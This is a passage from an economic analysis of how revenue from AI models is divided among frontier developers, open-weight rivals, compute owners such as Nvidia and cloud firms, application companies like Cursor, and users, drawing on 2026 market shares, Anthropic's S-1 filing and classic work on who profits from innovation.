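In 2025 open-weight models were much cheaper than closed ones, but most buyers still chose closed ones. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with equal benchmark scores, yet open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens stayed below 30%. Nagle and Yue (2025) also used OpenRouter data in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* and found that closed models averaged 80% of tokens and over 95% of revenue, at about six times the price of open ones.

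Nagle and Yue then looked for cases where customers had chosen a closed model even though an open one scored higher and cost less. Switching in those cases would have saved customers between 57% and 80% of everything they spent on OpenRouter. Nagle and Yue scaled this up to a saving of about $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025, and closed developers would have lost at least that much revenue. The estimate is rough, since OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, and alternative methods gave totals from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. It also leaves out anything that benchmarks don't measure. Nagle and Yue suggest that buyers may have stayed with closed models because of switching costs, trust in a brand or reluctance to use foreign models, but they could not separate these reasons with their data.

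Buyers began moving to open-weight models in large numbers in the spring of 2026. The table combines Vaughan-Nichols's August figures with those in two of Vercel's own reports, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*.

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens on Vercel | Open-weight share of spending |
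|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | nearly 9% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

In October the German technology site heise online (2026) reported that the share of tokens had passed 70%. Much of the early growth came from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had under 1% of Vercel's tokens in April. By July its V4 Flash was the most used model on Vercel, with nearly a fifth of all tokens.

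The August shares imply that customers paid nearly eight times as much for the average closed token as for the average open one. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that the average price of all tokens on Vercel fell 23.2% that month as use shifted toward open models. Closed developers' share of spending fell from over 96% in June to 86% in August, but their revenue would have stayed the same if total spending had grown by about 12% over that period. Spending on Vercel had grown 27% in June alone.

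A similar reversal has occurred on OpenRouter. Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, puts the open-weight share of classifiable tokens at 69.1%. In the week to 22 November, six Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, and one version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash accounted for 65 trillion (Yicai Global, *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, 2026). A year earlier, all the models on OpenRouter together processed 7.2 trillion tokens in a week.

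Both marketplaces attract customers who like to compare models, and their figures exclude developers' direct sales. They also leave out a great deal of open-weight use. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Fireworks, one of the larger hosts, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day on models its customers have customized. That is more than all of OpenRouter, which averages about 30 trillion a day. Lambert warns that every available measure of open-model use is very imprecise.

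Open-weight competition can reduce developers' revenue even if no customers leave, because developers may cut prices to keep them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna is a closed model, but its price per token read is a ninth of what the cheapest host charges for Ergo. Such price cuts lower p, the share of the gain that users pay for, but hardly change s, the frontier developers' share of model spending, so the Vercel shares alone would understate the lost revenue.

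Among the most capable models, the price gap has narrowed because open models have become more expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and costs $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, far more than its predecessor and about as much as a mid-range Western model (The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*). The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an average cost of $0.94 per task for K3, against $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. K3 was therefore about 10% cheaper than Sol, whereas the gap in 2025 was 90%. The 2025 figure compares the price of tokens rather than whole tasks, but the cost of a task is closer to what customers care about.

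### How far open models lag behind

The capability lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a given level of capability and an open-weight model first matching it. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, or eight points on an index that combines many benchmarks. That was about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. Some abilities take longer to match. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists lags of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months on a visual test that involves furniture assembly.

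Cloutier and colleagues believe that the lag is shrinking. They divide recent AI history into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. For models that reason step by step, it took 8.5 months. For agents, it took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and six months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They conclude that the time halves with each era. But three eras are few for a trend, and the choice of models and benchmarks was partly subjective. They also say the gap reopens whenever a frontier developer finds a new approach, so a short lag at the end of one era is little help in predicting the lag at the start of the next.

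Public benchmarks probably make open models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on tasks that resemble a public test, and those trying to catch up have a strong reason to do so.

In Amazon's results, Ergo also compared better with closed models on a public benchmark than on private tasks. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Ergo scored 74.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9, both ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 71.3. Amazon (2026) also tested the models on tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of Ergo's training. On those, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 80.8, Ergo 65.4 and Kimi 58.6. Amazon had an incentive to present Ergo favorably, which makes the large deficit more believable.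 Ergo did beat GPT-5.5, which came out a little over seven months earlier, so its lag on these tasks may be about seven months or less.

These results suggest that open-weight models lag by around four months on well-known tests and perhaps six to ten months on unfamiliar work, which is mostly what customers pay for.

### Why many buyers still choose closed models

In demanding work, a model costs little compared with a mistake. The difference in cost between Kimi K3 and Opus 4.8 was 86 cents per task. At $100 an hour, a programmer earns that in about half a minute, so the more expensive model pays for itself if it saves half a minute of checking per task.

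Developers that sell large volumes of simple work are more exposed to open-weight competition than those that sell the hardest work. In June, Anthropic processed 32% of Vercel's tokens and received 61% of the spending. Anthropic's revenue run rate kept climbing from July to October while the open-weight share of Vercel's tokens roughly doubled, so most of those cheap tokens evidently did not replace Anthropic's sales. DeepSeek's gains in July were concentrated in consumer-facing work such as personal assistants, where Google's share of tokens fell by more than half in a month.

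Reliability is another reason to pay more. Kimi K3 answered more of Artificial Analysis' factual questions correctly than its predecessor, but its hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have declined to answer, rose from 39% to 51%. An open model's accuracy can also vary between hosts, and Artificial Analysis now publishes an index of these differences. A business that buys directly from the developer has one company to hold responsible when something goes wrong.

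Customers also buy the software built around a model. Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, yet their own firm prefers Fable for daily work, partly because of products such as Claude Code. They also report that OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a model every 51 days on average. If an open model takes five months to match one of these, newer ones will already be on sale.

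Frequent releases protect revenue only while customers have tasks that older models can't do. Mozilla estimates that open and closed models can both handle tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, and that closed models reach tasks of eight to twelve hours about four months before open ones. The estimate uses a lenient standard, which counts a model as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time. Still, if most paid work is short tasks, the premium for the newest model will apply to a small part of the market.

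### What would change the lag

Restrictions on computing power could widen the gap between open-weight and closed models. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule has required licenses since 19 November 2026 for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Those companies had used data centers abroad to access chips they couldn't import. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

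Slower releases matter because a published model falls further behind the frontier every month. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and each is four months behind at release. Just before the next release, its latest model is ten months behind. With a year between releases, it would be sixteen months behind. Other companies' releases would fill some of the gap, but the rule affects all Chinese developers that depend on such data centers.

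Frontier developers can also make distillation harder by hiding a model's intermediate reasoning, limiting how much one account may use, and closing accounts that seem to be copying. A determined rival could spread its requests over many accounts or buy access through resellers, so these measures would probably slow imitation more than prevent it.

Mozilla reports that policymakers in Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A commentator quoted by Axios argued that the heads of American AI companies would not lobby against open-weight models unless they considered them a serious competitive threat. But concern about misuse could also motivate this lobbying, so it may not mean the companies expect open-weight models to reduce their revenue.

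American open-weight models could offset the restrictions on Chinese ones. Amazon designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centers, so the November rule does not prevent a successor to Ergo. The lag would also shrink if progress at the frontier slowed or if developers waited longer to sell finished models, since rivals would have more time to catch up.

### The lag compared with the payback time

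A developer's payback time is the cost of training a model divided by the monthly margin from selling it. In the example at the start of this section, a training cost of $1 billion and a monthly margin of $200 million give a payback time of five months. If rivals match the model sooner than that, and the price falls to the cost of running it, the developer never fully recovers the training cost.

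Greater capability doesn't remove this problem. Suppose the next model is so much better that the developer can charge $9 per million tokens instead of $5, with the same running cost and volume. The monthly margin doubles to $400 million. If training costs also double, payback still takes five months, and a four-month lag causes a loss of $400 million instead of $200 million.

A developer also earns less when open models catch up quickly. Suppose an open model matches this better one after a month, and the developer keeps all its customers by cutting its price to $1. It earns $450 million in the first month and $50 million in each of the next eleven, or $1 billion over the year. The weaker model would have earned $2.2 billion if nobody had matched it for eight months. The better model therefore earns less than half as much, although its users gain more.

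Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how close the leading developers are to this point. In the first nine months of 2026, with open models four to ten months behind, its operating loss was only about 4% of revenue, including the cost of developing its next models. It had little margin to absorb a much shorter lag unless its sales kept growing faster than its spending on training.

Commoditization also tends to limit itself, because developers that cannot recover their costs will eventually spend less on training, leaving their imitators less to copy. Capability can keep rising while prices stay near the cost of running the models only if someone with another source of income, such as a cloud company or a government, pays for the training.

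## Payments to the owners of computing power

Open-weight and closed models run on much the same chips in the same kinds of data center. When chips are scarce, the companies that make or own them can charge far more than the chips cost to provide. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, reported an operating profit of $77.5 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. That was more than four times Anthropic's total sales in its latest quarter.

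### Scarcity rent

A scarcity rent is the part of a price that exceeds the cost of supply, counting a normal return on investment as a cost. It lasts only until supply catches up with demand. In 1817 the English economist David Ricardo explained farm rents in a similar way. Where fertile land is limited, farmers bid against one another for it until the landowner receives most of the gain from a good field.

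Suppose it costs an owner $1.50 an hour to provide a chip. Ten developers with similar models can each earn $5 an hour, after their other costs, by running their model on a chip. Together they want 150 chips, but only 100 exist. Any developer left without chips gains by offering slightly more than the current price, so the price rises until it is close to $5. The owner's rent is then nearly $3.50 an hour per chip.

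Now suppose engineers find a way to get twice as many tokens from each chip, and tokens still sell for the same price. A chip can then earn $10 an hour. All ten developers know the method, so they bid the rent for a chip up to nearly $10 an hour, and the chip owners receive the gain from the engineers' work.

A developer with an advantage over the others makes more profit. If its model earns $8 an hour on a chip while everyone else's earns $5, it has to pay only slightly more than $5 for the chip and keeps almost $3. When chips are scarce, their owners therefore capture the gains that all developers share, but not the gains from being ahead.

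If the owners install another 60 chips, supply exceeds demand and the price drops toward $1.50. It may drop below that for a while, because an owner who has already bought a chip earns more by renting it out cheaply than by leaving it idle. Competition would then also force developers with interchangeable models to pass the savings on to their customers.

### Why expensive chips need not reduce revenue

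A higher chip price reduces a developer's profit but not its revenue, and could even increase the latter. If every developer raised token prices to cover the cost of chips, and the price elasticity of demand were below one, customers would buy fewer tokens but spend more on them. High compute costs alone therefore cannot produce decoupling.

A developer loses revenue when it cannot get enough chips to serve its customers. If customers would buy 70 trillion tokens a month at $5 per million, and the developer has capacity for 50 trillion, it takes in $250 million a month instead of $350 million. It could recover some of the difference by raising its price, or by moving chips from research to paying customers, which would leave less computing power for developing next year's model.

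A compute owner can also take customers from the developers it supplies. Amazon rents chips to Anthropic and sells its own model, Ergo. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a warning to investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own need for chips first and use what they learn about Anthropic's business to compete with it. All three companies have also invested in Anthropic and buy its products. But Google is also a frontier developer, so a customer who moves from Claude to Gemini does not necessarily reduce frontier developers' combined revenue.

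Contracts can also leave the developer with less revenue when the compute owner records the sale and passes on only part of the money, or none, as with Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models.

### Token prices and chip rents in 2026

Token prices and chip rents moved in opposite directions in 2026, as Phillips reported at the end of November. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* was $0.65 per million tokens on 21 November, down from $0.79 a week earlier and a peak of $2.07 in late May. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rented for $3.10 an hour and the newer B200 for $6.94, according to Silicon Data's rental indexes.

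Measures of chip rents can differ a lot, partly because some use advertised prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour for an H100 in mid-October, 29% more than the $2.74 in an index of actual transactions. The transaction price is the better guide to what owners earn. At that price, an H100 rented around the clock brings in about $24,000 a year before electricity and other costs.

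The two indexes track the price per token and the price per hour, which is not enough to establish Phillips's conclusion that AI costs the industry more to provide than it can charge, and that the gap is widening. The number of tokens a chip produces in an hour matters just as much. Suppose a chip rents for $2.50 an hour and produces 4 million tokens, which sell at $2 per million. Rent is 31% of the $8 in sales. Later the rent rises to $3.10 and the token price falls to $0.65 per million, but better software and smaller models let the chip produce 16 million tokens an hour. Sales are now $10.40, and rent is 30% of them.

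A developer's accounts show how much of its revenue it spends on compute. This is a more direct measure than a chip's output per hour, which varies between models and is rarely public.

### Anthropic's compute bill

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file to sell shares to the American public. A week later it added third-quarter results. The table takes revenue figures from Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and compute costs from the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai and from Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Some entries are calculated from the totals and growth rates in these sources.

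| Quarter | Revenue | Compute costs | Compute costs per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $2.51 |
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | $2.0 billion | $1.48 |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $0.72 |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.58 |

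Until June 2026, Anthropic's accounts were evidence against Phillips's conclusion. Its compute costs grew quickly, but its revenue grew much faster, so compute took a shrinking share of revenue. This trend reversed in the third quarter. According to Rijo, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term agreements, about half of its compute bill for the quarter, and told investors that this compute cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts.

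That premium is the clearest evidence of a scarcity rent in the filing. If it was 50%, for example, the same capacity would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, and the extra $1.7 billion would equal 10% of the quarter's revenue. Anthropic chose to pay the higher price, presumably because going without the chips would have hurt it more, through lost sales or slower research.

Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second, was due to $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without them, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's adjusted operating margin, which excludes those charges and pay in shares, fell from 19% to 15%. Price cuts and discounts reduced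 revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, equal to 3.5% of third-quarter sales. Anthropic was paying more for some of its chips and charging less for some of its tokens, but it still earned an adjusted profit.

Anthropic's gross margin was also high. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put its cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, which implies a gross margin of about 85% on revenue of $16.3 billion. OpenAI's adjusted gross margin, as reported early in the year, was 33%, but the two figures cover different periods, and OpenAI serves far more people for free.

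Most of what Anthropic pays chip owners is for research and new models, as it tries to stay ahead of its rivals. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's compute bill for the first half of the year at $8.9 billion, with less than a third of it for serving customers. Anthropic could cut research and report a large profit for a while, but the profit would probably not last long because open-weight models are four to ten months behind.

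Expensive chips also make it harder to recover the cost of a model before rivals match it. If chip rents add 50% to the cost of both training and running the model in the earlier example, the training bill rises from $1 billion to $1.5 billion and the monthly margin falls from $200 million to $175 million, so payback takes more than eight and a half months instead of five.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

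The October filing gave no total for Anthropic's compute commitments, so journalists worked out their own. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, started from seven contracts worth $630 billion and counted only the 70% that Anthropic cannot cancel, which comes to $441 billion. Parekh instead added up the commitments to every partner, including about $161 billion in leases for Google's chips through the chip designer Broadcom, and arrived at about $800 billion.

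The amended filing replaced these estimates with a total of $895.4 billion, which includes agreements signed after the end of September. Yicai reports that $213.8 billion of this carries termination rights or conditions that must be met first, such as a partner finding the money to build a data center. The other $682 billion or so has neither. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) adds that $447.5 billion is due by the end of 2030 and the rest by 2045. The $447.5 billion is close to Tully's $441 billion only by coincidence, since the first figure is based on when payment is due and the second on whether Anthropic can cancel.

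OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus, so its commitments are harder to compare. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but that total does not separate binding contracts from plans.

The next twelve months matter more than the total for judging whether Anthropic can pay. It has to pay $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, these payments alone would exceed a year's sales, which would be $67.8 billion. Some of the money is for equipment and leases whose cost Anthropic will spread over several years in its accounts, so the payments would reduce reported profit less than they reduce cash. According to Nolan, Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, which gives it time.

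Herrera and Kahn point out that Anthropic must pay for much of its computing capacity whether or not it uses it, while its customers have promised much less. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had yet to book, a fifth of what it owes over the following year. It has been offering business customers cheaper tokens if they commit to a minimum spend over several years, which makes its revenue more certain but reduces its revenue per token.

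Fixed commitments to pay for computing power could reduce revenue across the industry if demand is lower than expected. A developer that rents chips by the hour loses money when it sells tokens for less than the rent, but one that must pay for the chips anyway gains from almost any sale that uses an idle chip. If several developers had such commitments, they would have reason to cut prices sharply, and their combined revenue would fall if the price elasticity of demand were below one. Large compute contracts would then have contributed to decoupling by lowering revenue, even though rent itself is only a cost.

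### What compute owners earn

Nvidia's data-center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October, 110% more than a year earlier. The company's gross margin was 74.8%, and its operating profit was 67% of sales. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) splits the data-center revenue into $60.1 billion from hyperscale customers (the largest cloud and internet companies) and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses.

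Cloud companies collect rent from developers and pay Nvidia for many of the chips. Much of the rent goes to the chipmaker when chips are the scarcest input, but the cloud company can keep more of it when power or finished buildings are scarcer. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised the three largest cloud companies at least $276.2 billion. Google's share is $121.3 billion, Amazon's is $110.0 billion and Microsoft's is $44.9 billion. The companies are paid only as they deliver the capacity, so the payments will be spread over many years.

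Nvidia's customers are mostly paying for capacity that they expect to need later, with money from their other businesses, lenders and investors. Anthropic's whole compute bill for its third quarter was less than a tenth of Nvidia's data-center sales. Nvidia's profits, which are sometimes cited as proof that compute owners are taking the gains from AI, therefore depend largely on expectations of future AI revenue. Buyers will not keep spending this way for years if that revenue fails to appear.

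This limits how far compute owners can prosper while developers earn little, because someone has to pay for the computing. Open-weight models allow both, since their users pay a host, the host pays for chips, and the company that trained the model may receive nothing. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026), by the data company Ornn, argues that demand for these models keeps older Nvidia chips useful for longer than many accountants assume. In its comparison of eleven open-weight and eight closed models, the cheapest suitable open model completed a task at about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. Such cheap models take business from frontier developers and give chip owners a reason to keep old machines running. Ornn sells data on chip prices, so it has some interest in an active rental market, but the mechanism is plausible.

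### How long the rents can last

High rents encourage companies to build more capacity, which eventually brings the rents down. Signs of this had appeared by late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply after years when the industry assumed that demand for Nvidia's chips was insatiable. The American rule that took effect on 19 November may have added to the excess by keeping some Chinese customers out of foreign data centers. Rents have been lower for only a few weeks and could easily rise again, so the drop does not yet cancel out the rise over the year.

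Investors have also become less sure that the rents will last. 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that the PHLX index of chip stocks had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Share prices reflect expected profits over many years, and Nvidia's sales were still doubling, so the fall is evidence of doubt about future income rather than of lower income now. Nvidia is exposed if the doubts prove right, because its commitments to suppliers have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, which is more than three times its quarterly revenue.

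Local opposition to new data centers could keep rents high. Phillips expects this opposition, which played a part in the November elections, to make AI more expensive to provide. Companies that already own data centers would benefit from limits on construction, as landlords do when a city stops issuing building permits.

Compute owners depend heavily on a few developers, which weakens their position. A cloud company that builds a $50 billion data center for one customer cannot easily find another customer that large, so it may have to accept a lower rent if the first runs short of money. Some of Anthropic's partners also depend on lenders to finance the capacity they have promised. Anthropic has warned investors that tighter credit could make this capacity late, smaller or more expensive.

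Developers are also trying to avoid paying the rents. Forlini reports that Anthropic has spent years on software that moves work between Nvidia's and AMD's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, which keeps costs down and makes it less dependent on any one supplier. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was designing its own chips with Broadcom. More chip designs should weaken Nvidia's pricing power, but total rents would fall less if factory capacity became scarce instead, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips.

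Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic will lease dedicated data centers from partners that find the land and power. Tully reports that Anthropic will buy the chips itself in some cases, and that chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data center's cost. Anthropic would then own some of the computing power it uses, so it would save on rent if chips stay scarce but take a loss on its equipment if they become plentiful. The plan is at an early stage, and Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million.

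### Signs in published accounts

Different divisions of the gains from AI would leave different marks in the accounts of developers and compute owners.

| Who keeps most of the gain | Developers' accounts | Compute owners' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Compute owners that rent out chips | Sales grow, but compute takes a steady or rising share | High margins, with old chips still rented well above cost |
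| Compute owners that sell models | Sales stall while owners' model sales grow | Model revenue grows faster than rent from developers |
| Developers | Sales grow and compute takes a falling share | Margins shrink as rents approach cost |
| Users | Sales stall although use keeps growing | Low rents, idle machines and losses on chips bought at high prices |

Anthropic's accounts matched the third row from early 2025 to June 2026, then moved toward the first row in the third quarter. Only the second and fourth rows involve low revenue for independent developers. If Anthropic replaces its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, as it plans, and its sales keep growing, compute should again cost less than half of its revenue. If the share stays near 58% after the switch, weak token prices are a more likely cause than a temporary chip shortage.

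Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the next quarter. The decline could reflect the cost of introducing its new Vera Rubin systems, so one quarter's margin is weak evidence about its pricing power. A longer decline combined with slowing sales would be better evidence that the scarcity of computing power was ending.

Reported profits at cloud companies also depend on how long they expect chips to last. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and earns $12,000 a year after running costs. If the owner spreads the purchase price over six years, it records an expense of $5,000 and a profit of $7,000 each year. Over three years, the annual expense is $10,000 and the profit is $2,000. An owner that assumes six years but has to scrap the chip after three will have reported $21,000 in profit on a chip that earned only $6,000 more than it cost, and must then record a $15,000 loss.

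## Gains kept by applications, large platforms and users

Developers can also lose income to the companies and people who use their models. A company that sells a coding tool may keep much of what programmers pay for it, and a search company may sell more advertising because AI has improved its answers. Economists have long known that inventors can earn very little from inventions that change an industry.

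### Who profits from an invention

*Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), by the economist David Teece, gives the standard explanation of why inventors can earn little from their inventions. An invention earns money only when someone manufactures it, sells it and supports customers. This requires factories, sales networks and repair services, which Teece called complementary assets. If rivals can easily copy the invention, most of the profit goes to whoever owns the complementary assets that are hardest to obtain.

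Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* uses the CAT scanner as its main example. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, developed the scanner, and EMI began selling it in the United States in 1973. EMI lost its lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. Hospitals needed training and servicing for such a complicated machine, and General Electric was already set up to provide them.

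An inventor's share of the gains from an invention depends partly on how easily the inventor can protect it. Coca-Cola can keep its formula secret, but nobody could stop others from using the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for planning. AI models fall in between, because a developer can hide a model's weights, but open-weight rivals match the model's abilities in four to ten months.

Owners of complementary assets have more bargaining power when those assets are hard to replace. An inventor of running shoes can hire almost any shoe factory, so factory owners have little bargaining power. A hospital's patient records and an office program that a company's whole staff already uses are much harder to replace. Teece argued that such assets become decisive once an industry settles on a standard design and starts competing on price. AI has only partly reached that stage, because the main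 chatbots and coding agents look much alike but the models inside them still change every few months.

William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured about 2.2% of the total gain from innovation since the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. He compared productivity growth with prices and profits, and found that most of the gain went into lower prices. If innovators had kept most of it, profits would have risen sharply whenever productivity did. Innovators kept about 7% of the gain at first, and Nordhaus judged that this extra profit shrank by about 20% a year.

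Suppose an innovation saves the economy $100 a year permanently. The innovator earns $7 in the first year, and its profit falls by 20% each year after that. If a dollar next year is worth 9% less than a dollar now, the profits are worth about $26 today and the savings about $1,200, so the innovator keeps roughly 2.2%.

Nordhaus used the estimate to question share prices during the internet boom. The value of "new economy" companies rose by about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. He calculated that this rise would be plausible if those companies could keep 90% of the gains from much faster productivity growth, about forty times the share innovators had kept in the past.

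The 2.2% is an average over very different innovations, including many small improvements that nobody owned, and it depends on how quickly profits are assumed to fade. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus added estimates for major industries and again concluded that innovators keep a tiny fraction of the gains. The bigger difficulty in applying these estimates to AI is that they measure profit above a normal return on investment, whereas revenue also has to pay for chips and salaries. A developer could receive revenue equal to 10% of the gain and keep only 2% as profit above a normal return. The estimates are a good reason to expect developers' profits to be small compared with AI's benefits, but they don't imply a limit on developers' revenue.

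### Application companies and the choice of model

An application company sells software, such as a coding tool or a legal research service, that runs on AI models. Its customers pay for finished work and often don't know which model produced it. The company can therefore send each request to the cheapest model that is good enough, a practice called routing.

Suppose an application company charges $100 a month and spends $60 of that on a frontier developer's models. It then moves 70% of that work to an open-weight model at a tenth of the price. The developer's income falls from $60 to $18, the open model costs $4.20, and the application company's margin rises from $40 to $77.80. Customers pay the same price for the same work. Competition between applications would probably lead the company to pass some of the saving on to them later, but the developer would still get $18.

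Cursor, a coding tool made by the start-up Anysphere, struggled to reach that position. The Decoder's *SpaceX bets 60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Cursor relied mainly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Sacra estimates that Cursor's annualized revenue rose from $1.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $4 billion in May 2026, but Cursor kept almost none of it. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* gives a gross margin of about −20%, which means that Cursor spent $1.20 on serving customers for every dollar they paid. Sacra's company profile puts the margin slightly above zero by April. The two estimates may cover different periods or count different costs.

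Growth alone didn't help Cursor, according to the market research firm IDC (2026). When customers used Cursor more, it had to buy more tokens from the same expensive suppliers, so its costs rose along with its sales.

Cursor responded by buying less from its model suppliers. It developed its own coding models, called Composer. Amplifying reports that these are built on open models from Moonshot, though Cursor says most of the work on the latest version is its own. In July it added a router that picks a model for each request. Sacra attributes the improvement in Cursor's margin to Composer and cheaper routing. This is the same process as in the $100 example, but Cursor started from a much worse position.

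SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models, completed its purchase of Anysphere on 14 August 2026, in a deal that valued the company at $60 billion in SpaceX shares. According to Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, Cursor brought in $608 million from 14 August to the end of September, an annual rate of about $4.6 billion. Sales were therefore still growing, but far more slowly than in the spring. SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build on 30 November and promised to keep offering other companies' models.

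That promise depends partly on its rivals. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI announced that it would cut off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. OpenAI has since reportedly extended access with no end date. Anthropic had cut off Windsurf, another coding start-up, in 2025 while OpenAI was in talks to buy it. A developer that cuts off a customer loses token sales, so the threat is most credible when the developer has a competing tool that might win over the customer's users.

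The purchase also makes developers' income harder to count. When a programmer moves from Claude to Grok, frontier developers' share of model spending falls only if SpaceX isn't counted as one of them.

### Customers that train models on their own data

Some companies adapt an open-weight model to their work by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples. This costs far less than training a model from scratch. Bridgewater, one of the world's largest hedge funds, published a test of fine-tuning in June 2026, using six document-analysis tasks that its investors consider trivial. The best general models scored around 50%, and below 80% even with prompts written by Bridgewater's experts. A Chinese open-weight model that Bridgewater had fine-tuned on examples labeled by those experts scored 84.7%, at about a fourteenth of the running cost. Bridgewater says its experts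 could not put all of their judgment into written instructions. The labeled examples are a complementary asset of the kind Teece described, because they suit one purpose and competitors can't buy them.

*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) found that the same approach worked for judging management research. A fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, judged 59.2% of the articles correctly. Frontier models averaged 31.1%, close to chance, and a majority vote of human experts was right on 41.6% of the articles where the vote wasn't tied. Fine-tuning this model and a larger one took about nine hours on an older Nvidia chip, which costs very little to rent.

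Good software around a model can have a similar effect. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 220 questions of the sort professional investors ask. The system built by the researchers' own company, Samaya, scored 56.0%, while Claude Fable 5, the best of the frontier models, scored 49.2% and cost about 2.2 times as much. Samaya also wrote the test, so the ranking deserves some suspicion. But Zhang and colleagues also found that the tools a model can use strongly affect its results, which is plausible and favors companies that know a particular trade well.

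It's unclear how much revenue developers lose this way. A general model that gets half the answers wrong would have earned little from Bridgewater's tasks, so the fine-tuned model may mostly have added to the gains from AI without replacing developers' sales. Few companies have as many expert-labeled examples as a large hedge fund, and those that do may have to repeat the work when better models come out. The loss would be larger if companies used fine-tuned models for work that frontier models already do well, such as routine coding.

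### AI income inside large platforms

A company can add AI to an established product and earn money that its accounts don't record as AI revenue. Suppose a social network sells $200 billion of advertising a year, and a better model for choosing which ads to show raises that by 5%. The company would report the extra $10 billion as advertising revenue. Meta, which earns nearly all its money from advertising, could gain a great deal this way without selling access to its AI models.

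Google's AI answers appear to have boosted its search engine, and therefore its search advertising, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*, which summarizes research by The Information. The size of the effect is hard to establish even with full access to Google's accounts, because they don't show how many users would have left for ChatGPT without AI answers. If some would have, AI could be worth billions to Google by protecting its advertising sales, even if search revenue didn't grow.

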